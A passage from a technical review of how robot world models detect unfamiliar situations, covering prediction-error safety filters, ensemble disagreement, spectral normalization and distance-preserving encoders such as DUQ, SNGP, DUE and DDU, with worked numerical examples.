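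A dynamics model can also use its input and still predict the consequences of an action incorrectly. Vakalis tested this on a simulated running cheetah with three copies of LeWorldModel. The test first checks whether the running speed can be read from real latent states, then whether the effect of an action can be read from the latent states that actually follow it. The model's predictions are evaluated only if both checks succeed. All three copies passed the checks, but their predictions of how an action would change the speed were worse than assuming no effect.

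The problem here was an error in the predicted change in the latent state, not feature collapse. The predicted change pointed in roughly the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change (1 means exactly the same direction), but its speed component was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A monitor that measured only the overall direction would have missed this. Five models built on a frozen vision encoder had a milder version of the problem, so its severity depends on the model.

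### Comparing imagined and real trajectories

To find a loss during imagination, Berger and colleagues compared imagined body positions with those reached by replaying the same actions in a simulator. They trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated movement tasks, added a decoder that reads body positions from latent states, and had each model imagine 50 steps. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the error in the body positions kept growing. The imagined trajectories had drifted towards latent states that were common in training. When the models received real observations along the way, the error from unfamiliar starts shrank, which suggests that it came from the imagined steps rather than the encoder. The drift may depend on the type of model, because Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement in DINO-WM kept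 rising over 50 imagined steps.

A robot can make a similar comparison while it works, one step at a time. The observed prediction error is

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

where ẑ is the latent state the model predicted and z is the one it encodes when the next image arrives. Cao and Bansal built a safety filter around this error. The filter uses the errors so far to set a radius around the next predicted state. It then searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value and bases its decision on that value. If the model has been predicting well, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost as usual. After large errors, the filter intervenes sooner.

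The radius is a quantile of past errors, and a simple rule adjusts which quantile to use:

α ← α + λ(0.2 − m)

Here m is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and the new radius is the value that a fraction 1 − α of past errors stayed below. With λ = 0.05, as in their arm experiments, each miss lowers α by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and each step without a miss raises α by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. Without a cap on the radius, this long-run miss rate holds for any sequence of errors, even in an unfamiliar environment. But Cao and Bansal cap the radius to keep the search away from meaningless latent states, and their guarantee for the capped version again requires the robot's trajectory to resemble the calibration recordings.

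### What observed prediction error caught

The observed prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone where ensemble disagreement had stayed low until the crash. The next image showed that the car had travelled farther than the model predicted, so the filter widened its radius and steered away from the obstacle in time. Cao and Bansal also tested ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold by comparing the value function with the target used to train it. Its warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the value function and its target came from the same wrong world model and therefore agreed. The detailed evidence comes from a single example drive, so it doesn't show how often the filters succeed.

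The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In some runs, the world model had only its ordinary errors. In others, Cao and Bansal either changed the length of its time step or delayed its images by two or four steps. With ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. With the added mismatches, it had the highest success rate.

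UNISafe had the fewest failures with the added mismatches, but it often left the task unfinished. Its disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold, and each time the backup controller took over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that disagreement is more common in this task than in the car example because the images are higher-dimensional and the contacts more varied. Stalling is usually better than breaking a vase, but which filter is preferable depends on how bad a failure is compared with an unfinished task.

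A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions and replayed them under four filters, for 480 runs in all. A good filter should prevent the failures without disrupting the successful throws.

In the familiar condition, every filter rescued a good number of throws. In the second condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. ACoFi and a filter with no adjustment for model error mostly failed to prevent this, but UNISafe and the filter based on prediction error did well. UNISafe could detect the jerk because the action was novel rather than the image.

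In the third condition, the images reached the world model ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second at the arm's control rate. Each image looked normal, and UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold in the example that Cao and Bansal plot. The prediction error stayed high because the delayed images no longer matched the arm's current actions. Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many throws in this condition as the next best filter, but UNISafe could not stall in these tests because the arm was replaying fixed recordings.

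The robot can measure observed prediction error only after it takes a step, whereas UNISafe can reject an action in advance. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The search also takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but that is still fast enough for the arm's 15 decisions per second.

The size of the error can also be a poor guide to what has changed, because it includes the model's own mistakes. Suppose a model usually predicts a position 1 centimetre too far to the right. If a motor fault now moves the arm half a centimetre to the right, the error shrinks to half a centimetre, and the faulty robot looks more reliable than the healthy one. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fault can lower the average squared error this way. A motor that responds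 too weakly can also lower the error, because smaller movements are easier to predict. For the weakest faults tested, the size of the error detected the change with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60.

Their alternative uses the direction of the error. It computes how the frozen world model's prediction would change if, for example, every command were slightly rotated or weakened, then looks for errors along those directions. On a real arm with its base joint 10 degrees off, which the joint sensors could not register, the method estimated 10.1 degrees from camera images. Correcting for this offset cut the arm's typical reaching error from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres. The method needs a list of possible faults in advance, which is reasonable to compile for motors but much harder for objects that might appear in a room.

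### When the encoder hides the next image too

Some monitoring methods rely on the assumption that anything unfamiliar will cause a prediction error. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that a robot state absent from training should produce a measurable error. This is reasonable for quantities that the model represents and predicts, but it can fail for an object that the encoder leaves out.

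Suppose someone puts a mug in the path of a robot arm, and the encoder removes it from every image. Let x and x′ be the current and next images with the mug, and y and y′ the images the camera would have taken without it. The observed prediction error with the mug present is

‖E(x′) − f(E(x), a)‖

where f is the dynamics model. If E(x) = E(y) and E(x′) = E(y′), this is exactly the error the robot would have measured without the mug. The encoder has removed the mug from the prediction and from the observation that should have corrected it.

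When the collapse is only approximate, the error can change a little. If the mug shifts each latent state by at most η, and f stretches distances by at most a factor L, the errors with and without the mug differ by at most

(1 + L) · η

With η = 0.01 and L = 2, that is 0.03. If ordinary errors range from 0.3 to 0.6, no threshold could detect this.

In Dreamer, the predicted and encoded latent states contain the same memory, so those numbers cancel when one state is subtracted from the other. In the car model described earlier, only 32 of the 544 numbers could contribute to the error. Training also pulls the encoded values of those 32 towards the predicted ones.

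The error will rise once the mug affects something the encoder does represent. When the arm hits the mug and slows down, its position no longer matches the prediction and the alarm goes off, but only after the collision. The same would presumably happen in the maze of Mootz and colleagues, where the encoder left out the block but received the ball's position and velocity directly. The ball would move as predicted until it bounced off the block.

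The slippery car was an easier case because the zone changed the car's motion well before the crash, and the encoder had learned to represent the car's position. Cao and Bansal's other tests changed the timing, the image delay or the force of a throw, which also affected things the model already tracked. None of the tests included a new object that has no effect until the robot reaches it.

Prediction error can be small even when control is completely lost. Toso and colleagues constructed encoders to drop every unstable part of a linear system. With these encoders, the observed prediction error would be zero while the real system moved further and further from its target.

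Combining disagreement with observed prediction error would catch more faults than either alone, since disagreement responds to unfamiliar actions in advance and prediction error responds to changed physics. The combination would not help with the mug, because both signals depend on the same encoder. The robot could instead compare the camera image with a decoded prediction. That comparison would include the mug, but a small object would again add little to the average pixel error.

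## Distance-preserving encoders and spectral normalization

The mug in the robot's path goes undetected because the encoder gives scenes with and without it almost the same latent state. Engineers can try to prevent this by designing the encoder so that every change to the image moves the latent state by at least a fixed fraction of that change. Most of the work on this idea dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns image classifiers. It produced four methods, DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU, that estimate uncertainty with one network instead of an ensemble. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* still covers DUQ and DDU, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, implements both.

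### A lower and an upper bound

The requirement is known as the bi-Lipschitz condition. An encoder E satisfies it if there are two positive constants, L₁ and L₂, such that for every pair of inputs x and x′

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the inputs. The lower bound prevents feature collapse. If L₁ is 0.1 and an unfamiliar image is at least 5 units from every familiar one, its latent state is at least 0.5 from every familiar latent state. The upper bound keeps the map smooth, so that a little camera noise can't throw the latent state somewhere else entirely.

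The upper bound does not prevent collapse, because an encoder that gives every image the same latent state satisfies it for any L₂, as van Amersfoort and colleagues point out in the DUQ paper. The lower bound also gives little protection if L₁ is tiny compared with L₂. Latent distance has no natural unit, so the useful quantity is the ratio L₂/L₁, which limits how many times further one change to the image can move the latent state than another change of the same size.

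The condition also depends on which distance d is used. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), who introduced SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call for a distance that reflects meaning, such as how much two sentences differ in meaning. The techniques below instead control the ordinary distance between a network's numerical inputs, which for camera images is the distance between pixel values.

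### The gradient penalty

DUQ's score for class c depends on how close an image's features f(x) come to the reference point e_c of that class:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates in the reference point, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is 1 at the reference point. With σ = 0.1, the value van Amersfoort's group used for images, the score is 0.61 when the coordinates are typically off by 0.1 and 0.011 when they are off by 0.3. DUQ uses the highest score over all classes as its measure of certainty.

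To keep the features from collapsing, the group added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of the scores changes as the image changes. The penalty is zero when the gradient's squared length is 1 and grows as the squared length moves above or below 1. Penalizing small gradients as well as large ones was essential. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane, a version that penalized only large gradients left DUQ with high confidence at points far from any training data.

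The group describes its explanation of why the penalty works as speculative. The gradient of a single number is one direction in image space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so 3,071 directions lie at right angles to the gradient. The penalty does not preserve sensitivity along any of them. Training also applies the penalty only at the training images, so the penalty does not directly control the network elsewhere.

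The penalty slows training because each step has to differentiate a quantity that is already a derivative. One pass through the training photographs took 27 seconds without it and 103 seconds with it. Five ordinary classifiers would have taken 105 seconds, so DUQ trained only slightly faster than an ensemble of that size. Once trained, DUQ was about a quarter slower than one ordinary classifier but about four times as fast as an ensemble of five.

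*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes an attempt to train DUQ with a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on ImageNet, a much bigger collection. Training did not reach a reasonable quality until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalization. They attribute the problem to the penalty, but it may not be the only cause. Liu and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-100 to an accuracy of 78.5 per cent, while Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, were unable to train it on that dataset, which they attribute to DUQ's classification loss.

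### Spectral normalization, step by step

Spectral normalization acts on the network's weights instead of its outputs at particular images, so its limit holds for every possible input. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to stabilise the training of image generators.

A network layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W. The most it can stretch any input is the largest singular value of W,

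σ(W) = max ‖Wh‖ / ‖h‖

where the maximum runs over all nonzero inputs. (This σ has nothing to do with DUQ's length scale.) Computing it exactly at every training step would be slow, so Miyato's group estimates it by power iteration:

1. Before training begins, choose a random vector u.
2. At each training step, compute v = Wᵀu and rescale v to length 1.
3. Compute a new u = Wv and rescale it to length 1.
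4. Take uᵀWv as the estimate of σ(W).
5. Divide W by this estimate, and use the result as the layer's weights.

Suppose W = diag(3, 1), which multiplies the first component of a vector by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Starting from u = (0.6, 0.8), the first round gives v = (0.91, 0.41), a new u = (0.99, 0.15) and a spectral norm estimate of 2.77. A second round gives 2.997. The estimate approaches 3 quickly because each round shrinks the second component of u ninefold relative to the first. In practice, one round per training step is enough, because the weights change only slightly between steps and each step starts from the previous u.

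After division by 3, the matrix is diag(1, 1/3), and the layer no longer stretches anything. If every layer and every activation function between layers stays within this limit, so does the whole network, because the stretching factors of successive layers multiply. Liu and colleagues use an adjustable limit c. They multiply W by c/σ(W) when σ(W) is above c and otherwise leave the weights unchanged.

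Spectral normalization does not set a lower bound on how far apart a layer keeps two inputs. For example, a layer with the matrix diag(3, 0) erases the second number of its input. Its largest singular value is 3, so normalization turns the matrix into diag(1, 0), which still erases the second number. The layer now satisfies the limit, but it maps both the familiar input (0.4, 0) and the unfamiliar input (0.4, 3), in which the warning light is lit, to (0.4, 0).

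Spectral normalization fixes only a layer's largest singular value, and Miyato and colleagues regard the freedom this leaves as an advantage. The layer can keep many directions if they are useful in training, whereas some older techniques fix the sum of the squared singular values, which favors putting everything into one direction. But a direction that never varies in the recordings is not useful in training, so the layer may not keep it, which is a problem for detecting novelty. Another technique pushes all the singular values towards 1, which would protect every direction in a layer with as many outputs as inputs, but Miyato and colleagues object that it destroys information about which directions matter.

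The upper bound is also harder to enforce in real networks. For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) estimate the stretching of most convolutional layers with an approximation that can be too low, in which case the rescaling divides by too little. They also found that batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a layer's output, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. In the networks they examined, 95 per cent of the channels had a factor above 1. SNGP did not constrain batch normalization, so they extended spectral normalization to cover it.

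### How residual layers supply the lower bound

The missing bound comes from the network's architecture. Many image networks consist of residual layers, which compute a correction g(x) and add it to their input:

F(x) = x + g(x)

Suppose g stretches distances by at most c, with c below 1. For any two inputs x and y,

F(x) − F(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y))

The second bracket is at most c‖x − y‖ long. Adding it to the first can therefore lengthen x − y by no more than that amount, or shorten it by no more than that amount, so

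(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖

*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) proves this and uses the result to build networks whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. The guarantee requires c < 1, because if c could be 1, the layer could learn g(x) = −x, and F(x) would be zero for every input.

The skip connection, which carries x past the correction, also reverses the effect of weight decay. In the encoder z = x₁ + w·x₂, weight decay pushed w towards zero and erased the warning light. In a residual layer, weight decay pushes the correction g towards zero, which leaves F(x) = x. The input (0.4, 3) then comes out unchanged. A direction that never varied in the recordings passes through by default, and training would have to learn a correction to remove it.

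The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the bounds of successive layers multiply. After ten layers, the lower and upper bounds are (1 − c)¹⁰ and (1 + c)¹⁰.

| Limit c on each correction | Lower bound after ten layers | Upper bound after ten layers | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

With c = 0.5, the theory allows one change to the image to move the latent state 59,000 times as far as another change of the same size. This ratio is close to the one in the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues, where moving the block shifted the latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the usual distance between scenes, so the guarantee would not have ruled out their result. The comparison is rough, because the changes to the maze images were not all the same size, and the bounds describe the worst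 case, in which all ten layers shrink the same difference as much as they can. A trained network may preserve distances much better, but showing this requires measuring the network itself.

A small c gives a useful guarantee but makes the network less flexible, since each layer can change its input only slightly. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes a similar loss of expressiveness in networks whose layers may not stretch distances at all. The image classifiers used larger limits. For DUE, van Amersfoort's group chose 3, the lowest limit that did not noticeably hurt accuracy. At that value 1 − c is negative, so the lower bound no longer guarantees that distances are preserved. Liu's group also needed a looser limit for convolutional layers than the theory allows. They note that a limit below 1 is sufficient for preserving distances but not necessary, and leave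 open whether something else keeps their networks from collapsing.

The derivation also assumes that a layer's output has as many numbers as its input, because otherwise x and g(x) could not be added. But an encoder has to shrink the image somewhere. The DUE paper acknowledges that the shrinking steps are not bi-Lipschitz and that the uncertainty therefore has no guarantee. Some networks avoid shrinking altogether, but they need far more memory. The DUQ group tried one and it worked well on the two crescents, but they could not get good results with it on images.

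### Scoring the distance

An encoder that preserves distances still needs to be followed by a component that responds to distance from the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on how far the features are from the boundary between classes, so it can be very confident about features far from all the training data if they lie well to one side of that boundary.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, derives what a classifier should do instead. If an input is unfamiliar, nothing in the training data determines its label. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is then an equal probability for every class. For an input that might be familiar or unfamiliar, the best prediction is a mixture:

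P(familiar) × the model's usual prediction + P(unfamiliar) × equal probabilities

The classifier therefore needs to estimate how likely the input is to be familiar. In this account, it bases that estimate on the input's distance from the training data, which requires both an encoder that preserves distances and an output that responds to them. The paper notes that assigning equal probabilities to the classes is cautious, and that some unfamiliar inputs resemble a known class closely enough to justify a better guess.

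#### SNGP: an approximate Gaussian process

SNGP combines spectral normalization in a residual network with a Gaussian process on the features. With a single training point, a process of this type has the variance

1 − k² / (1 + r)

where r is the noise level and k = exp(−D²/2) is the similarity between the new features and the training point's, a distance D away. If r is 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. If the encoder has collapsed an unfamiliar image to within 0.01 of the training point, the variance is still 0.01. The process can report only the distance it receives.

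An exact Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training image. In SNGP, Liu and colleagues approximate the process with 1,024 randomly chosen cosine functions of the features. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of these cosines, and the remaining uncertainty about the weights gives its variance. SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary classifier and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten.

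They also tested each half of the method separately on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, the small photographs of animals and vehicles. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
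| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

In each column, the network was trained on the dataset named before "vs" and had to recognise inputs from the other as unfamiliar. Either half of SNGP clearly improved detection on its own with ten classes, but only the combination helped with 100, which fits the argument that both halves are necessary. The scoring favours SNGP, however, because Liu's group used a formula they had found to work better for distance-aware models.

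#### DUE: a Gaussian process with inducing points

DUE's approximation uses inducing points instead of random cosines. These are a small set of learned positions among the features that stand in for the whole training set. Ten were enough for CIFAR-10. One pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the same network trained as an ordinary classifier.

Van Amersfoort's group argues that because the cosine approximation uses a fixed number of cosines, enough data will determine all the weights and shrink the variance everywhere, even where there are no data. They show this on a curve with a gap in its training points. After 1,000 points, SNGP's uncertainty was properly high inside the gap. After a million, it was as low there as anywhere else, while DUE's stayed high. World models often train on very many frames, so the difference could matter for a robot.

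DUE scored an AUROC of 0.958 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, compared with 0.932 for an ordinary classifier and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. Its classification accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary classifier's (95.6 against 96.2 per cent). The same kind of Gaussian process on a network without the distance constraint scored an AUROC of 0.876, although, as with the other deep-kernel method, the networks also differed in architecture.

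DUE can also predict continuous quantities, which DUQ's loss does not allow. In a test on predicting how infants and their families would respond to a support programme, researchers referred a tenth of the cases to an expert. The typical error on the remaining cases was 0.48 when they used DUE's uncertainty to select which cases to refer, compared with 0.91 when they selected them at random.

#### DDU: a density fitted afterwards

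DDU is the simplest of the four. Mukhoti and colleagues train an ordinary classifier with residual layers and spectral normalization, then run the training images through it and fit a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance to the features of each class. The density of a new image is the sum of these Gaussians at its features, weighted by how common each class is. A low density means the image is unfamiliar. The classifier's output measures ambiguity between known classes, so DDU separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which neither DUQ nor SNGP does.

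On ImageNet, the group tested whether DDU could recognise ImageNet-O, a difficult set of images from outside the known classes. With ResNet-50, a residual network, DDU scored 71.3 per cent, where 50 is chance. The ordinary classifier scored 51.4, and the better of two scores from an ensemble of three was 62.4. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU scored only 54.3, below the ensemble's 60.6. This supports the case for residual layers, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

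Mukhoti and colleagues also applied DDU to each pixel in a task where the network labels every pixel of a street or household scene by object type. In one example, the density was low across a region that the network had labelled wrongly. A score for each location would let a small object stand out, as with pixel error averaged over patches. DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three networks.

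#### Comparing the results

Three of the papers report an AUROC for the same test, telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers.

| Method | DUQ paper (ResNet-18) | DUE paper (Wide ResNet) | DDU paper (Wide ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| DUQ | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| SNGP | – | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| DUE | – | 0.958 | – |
| DDU | – | – | 0.979 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.977 |

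In each column, the paper's own method did best among the single networks listed, though in the DUE paper the other deep-kernel method, which reached 0.959 with a constrained encoder, was level with DUE. The ordinary classifier improved by 0.038 between the first column and the last, which is more than DUQ gained over it in any column. In the DDU paper, DUQ and SNGP scored slightly below the ordinary classifier on this test, though SNGP beat it on harder pairs of datasets. The larger network, and perhaps the way each group trained it, mattered about as much as the special output layer. Only DUE and DDU clearly beat the ordinary classifier here, and DDU does so with a density that takes a few lines of code to fit.

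Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, proposed dropping the distance constraint. They object that the gradient penalty is slow and that spectral normalization restricts the design to residual layers. Their network instead compares its features with a set of learned reference vectors, and extra loss terms keep those vectors apart. They also argue that a small upper bound makes collapse worse because it concentrates the outputs around their mean. That argument is weak, because halving every feature halves the upper bound and brings the outputs closer together but leaves all the relative distances unchanged.

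### Fitting such an encoder to a world model

The tests of all four methods used classifiers, and only DUE's also included regression, so their scores do not show how well the idea would work inside a robot's world model. The methods' components transfer to one fairly easily, but a designer who replaced only the encoder and kept the ensemble of dynamics models would probably gain less than they hoped.

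The two-number encoder shows why. With w = 1, it keeps the warning light, and the unfamiliar input (0.4, 3) gets the latent state 3.4, far outside the familiar range from 0 to 1. Suppose each latent state in the recordings is 0.9 times the previous one, and two dynamics models have learned factors of 0.89 and 0.91. At 3.4, their predictions are 3.03 and 3.09. If each predicts a variance of 0.5, the divergence that UNISafe uses is about 0.001, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two models. The models therefore nearly agree, even though the encoder separates the unfamiliar input from the familiar ones.

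Preserving distances allows the dynamics models to disagree more but does not guarantee that they will, because the earlier bound on disagreement is only an upper limit. The models may all extrapolate in the same way, especially when they share an architecture and the recordings follow a simple pattern.

Ensembles of classifiers do this on simple data. On the two crescents, the networks in van Amersfoort's ensemble all divided the plane with nearly the same diagonal line, and were confident everywhere except close to it. Liu's group similarly trained an ensemble on two flattened clouds of points, and it was confident about a third cloud far from both. Those networks received the raw coordinates, so their input did distinguish the new points from the training data. Ensembles did much better on photographs, and van Amersfoort's group suspects this is because networks can differ more on complicated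 data. A designer can't count on such differences for a robot whose latent dynamics may be quite simple.

A score that measures distance or density directly does not depend on disagreement. In the two-number example, if the familiar states are spread evenly, they have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. A value of 3.4 is then about ten standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve fitted to them, far enough for any sensible threshold to flag it.

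In a model like Dreamer, the image-processing layers could become residual layers with spectral normalization. These layers have to be in place while the world model trains, because rescaling the weights of a finished encoder would change its latent states, and the dynamics model would no longer fit them. After training, the engineer would freeze the model and encode the recordings, as Seo and colleagues already do before training their ensemble, and then fit a density to the latent states. DDU fits one Gaussian per class, but a robot's recordings usually have no classes, so the engineer could fit a single Gaussian or one for each cluster of similar frames. Alternatively, a Gaussian process like DUE's could learn to predict a continuous quantity such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

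It seems better to compute the score on the features inside the encoder, before they are combined with the memory, than on the full latent state. In the car's latent state, 512 of the 544 numbers are memory, so a density over all of them would mostly measure whether the recent history was ordinary. Fang and colleagues' measurements on LeWorldModel are consistent with this, since novelty could be detected from the inner features there but not from the final latent states.

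The density over image features would supplement the ensemble by checking each real camera image once, when it arrives, while the ensemble evaluates the imagined steps. In Seo and colleagues' car test, a density over latent states did much worse than ensemble disagreement at evaluating imagined steps. Liu and colleagues likewise expect SNGP to complement ensembles, since it improves the features of one network while an ensemble averages over several.

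The two alarms also call for different responses. When the ensemble's predictions for a proposed action disagree, the filter can look for a backup action on which they agree. When the image itself is unfamiliar, every prediction, including the one for the backup, starts from an unreliable latent state. The safest response is then usually to stop, if the robot can stop safely.

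## How far distance preservation can be relied on

The residual-layer bounds do not cover an encoder that reduces the dimension of its input, such as one that turns the car's 49,152 pixel values into a latent state of 544 numbers. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that a map from more dimensions to fewer can never be bi-Lipschitz, so no choice of weights can restore the guarantee.

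The proof rests on a theorem L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911. A bi-Lipschitz encoder would be continuous and give every image its own latent state, and the reverse map would be continuous too. The 49,152-dimensional space of images would then fit inside a 544-dimensional space by bending and stretching alone, which Brouwer's theorem rules out. With or without spectral normalization, every continuous encoder that compresses its input in this way gives some pairs of different images exactly the same latent state.

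The two-number encoder z = x₁ + w·x₂ has the same problem. Setting w = 1 makes a bright warning light detectable, but a faint light can still be missed if the obstacle is also in a slightly different place. The input (0.3, 0.1), for example, gets the state 0.4, the same as the familiar input (0.4, 0). Changing w changes which inputs share a state, but some different inputs will share one for any value of w.

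Smith and colleagues also describe how to find such pairs. Around any image, at least 48,608 independent directions of change leave the car's latent state unchanged to a first approximation. A step of length s in one of these directions moves the latent state by only about s². The program recomputes the directions before each new step. With s = 0.01, a thousand steps cover a distance of 10 in image space but move the latent state by about 0.1. Making the steps ten times smaller reduces that to about 0.01 over the same distance.

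However, most possible images look like static, and no camera will ever record them. Views of the car's familiar environment depend only on the car's two coordinates and its heading, so they form a curved three-dimensional surface within the space of images. A latent state of 544 numbers has ample room to keep all the points on that surface apart. An encoder can therefore preserve distances on a restricted set of images like this one. But an unfamiliar object moves the image off the surface, and preserving distances on the surface does not determine which departures from it the encoder will register.

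### What survives downsampling

If the guarantee fails for every network that compresses images, it can't explain why SNGP, DUE and DDU often work. Smith and colleagues instead base their explanation on how image networks shrink their input.

A common way to downsample is a strided convolution, which is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding pixels. With a stride of 2, the network keeps every second pixel in each direction. The ordinary convolution can sit inside a residual layer that preserves distances, so the loss of distance information comes from discarding pixels.

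Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0. Keeping every second pixel gives a row of 1s, just as a uniformly bright row would. Blurring the row first gives 0.5 everywhere, like a uniformly grey row, so the stripes disappear either way. A pattern that repeats every 20 pixels survives because the remaining pixels still show its shape. In general, a network that halves the resolution twice can preserve patterns that take at least eight pixels to repeat.

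For the lower bound to hold, the residual layers must also preserve these broad patterns until the network discards pixels. A convolution scales each spatial frequency separately, and batch normalization scales them all equally. A ReLU mixes frequencies because it sets part of the image to zero. However, Smith and colleagues prove that it cannot enlarge the low-frequency part of the difference between two images, provided that low frequencies dominate that difference. If the correction that a residual layer adds to its input also multiplies distances by at most a constant below 1, the layer preserves at least a fixed share of the low-frequency difference. Discarding pixels does not change that part of the difference, so the lower bound still holds.

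This fits the results on photographs. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so a photo of a house number probably differs from a photo of a frog in broad areas of colour and shade that a network can preserve in its features.

Smith and colleagues tested the theory on small residual networks. When each correction had a limit below 1, the corrections shrank the low-frequency differences between every pair of clothing pictures tested, at every layer. The assumption behind the proof held for 86 per cent of the inputs, but for only 18 to 51 per cent of the features at later layers. The researchers suspect that the assumption is stricter than necessary.

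They also tested a network without spectral normalization. Its corrections shrank the low-frequency differences in at least 86 per cent of pairs at every layer, about the same as with limits of 6 or 9. The loose limits that image classifiers use in practice may therefore contribute little to this effect. All the pairs came from a familiar dataset, so the check does not show how far apart the networks keep unfamiliar and familiar images.

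Smith and colleagues then searched deliberately for failures by changing 1,000 images in small steps chosen to leave their features almost unchanged. They found very different images with nearly the same features, even when they allowed only broad, low-frequency changes. The low-frequency search stopped finding such images only after they added a blurring filter behind every residual layer, which greatly reduced accuracy. These searches look for worst cases, which a camera may rarely produce.

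In theory, distance preservation is less reliable for small objects. A change to a single pixel spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so if a network blurs an image and keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, only a sixteenth of the squared difference remains, and the distance shrinks to a quarter. An object several pixels wide loses less, and a broad shadow loses almost nothing. A network can avoid this loss by moving fine detail into extra channels before it discards pixels, but training rewards this only for detail that varied in the recordings and helped with the task.

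### Pixel distance and meaningful distance

Even an encoder that preserved every pixel distance exactly could give a robot the wrong warning. Suppose a shadow falls across a quarter of a 128-by-128 image and lowers the brightness there by 0.2. It changes 4,096 pixels with three colour values each, so the image moves a distance of

√(4,096 × 3 × 0.2²) ≈ 22

A small obstacle that covers 40 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 moves it only

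√(40 × 3 × 0.5²) ≈ 5.5

The harmless shadow therefore counts as four times as unfamiliar as the obstacle. If the alarm threshold is high enough that the shadow doesn't trigger it, the obstacle won't trigger it either. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per colour value also typically puts two images of exactly the same scene about 6.3 apart.

Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) make the same objection more generally in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*. In spaces with very many dimensions, most samples are almost equally far apart, so ordinary distance is a poor measure of how similar they are.

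A good density model can partly correct this error. DDU's Gaussians measure a departure relative to the usual variation in that direction, so a shadow registers as a small departure if the recordings contain many shadows. The obstacle can then stand out if the encoder has kept information about it. The correction fails for changes that are harmless but new, such as the first shadow from a crane outside the window.

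### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

The original papers mostly tested whether uncertainty could separate two sets of images. Postels and colleagues tested whether it could also identify a network's mistakes when familiar images were gradually altered. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity.

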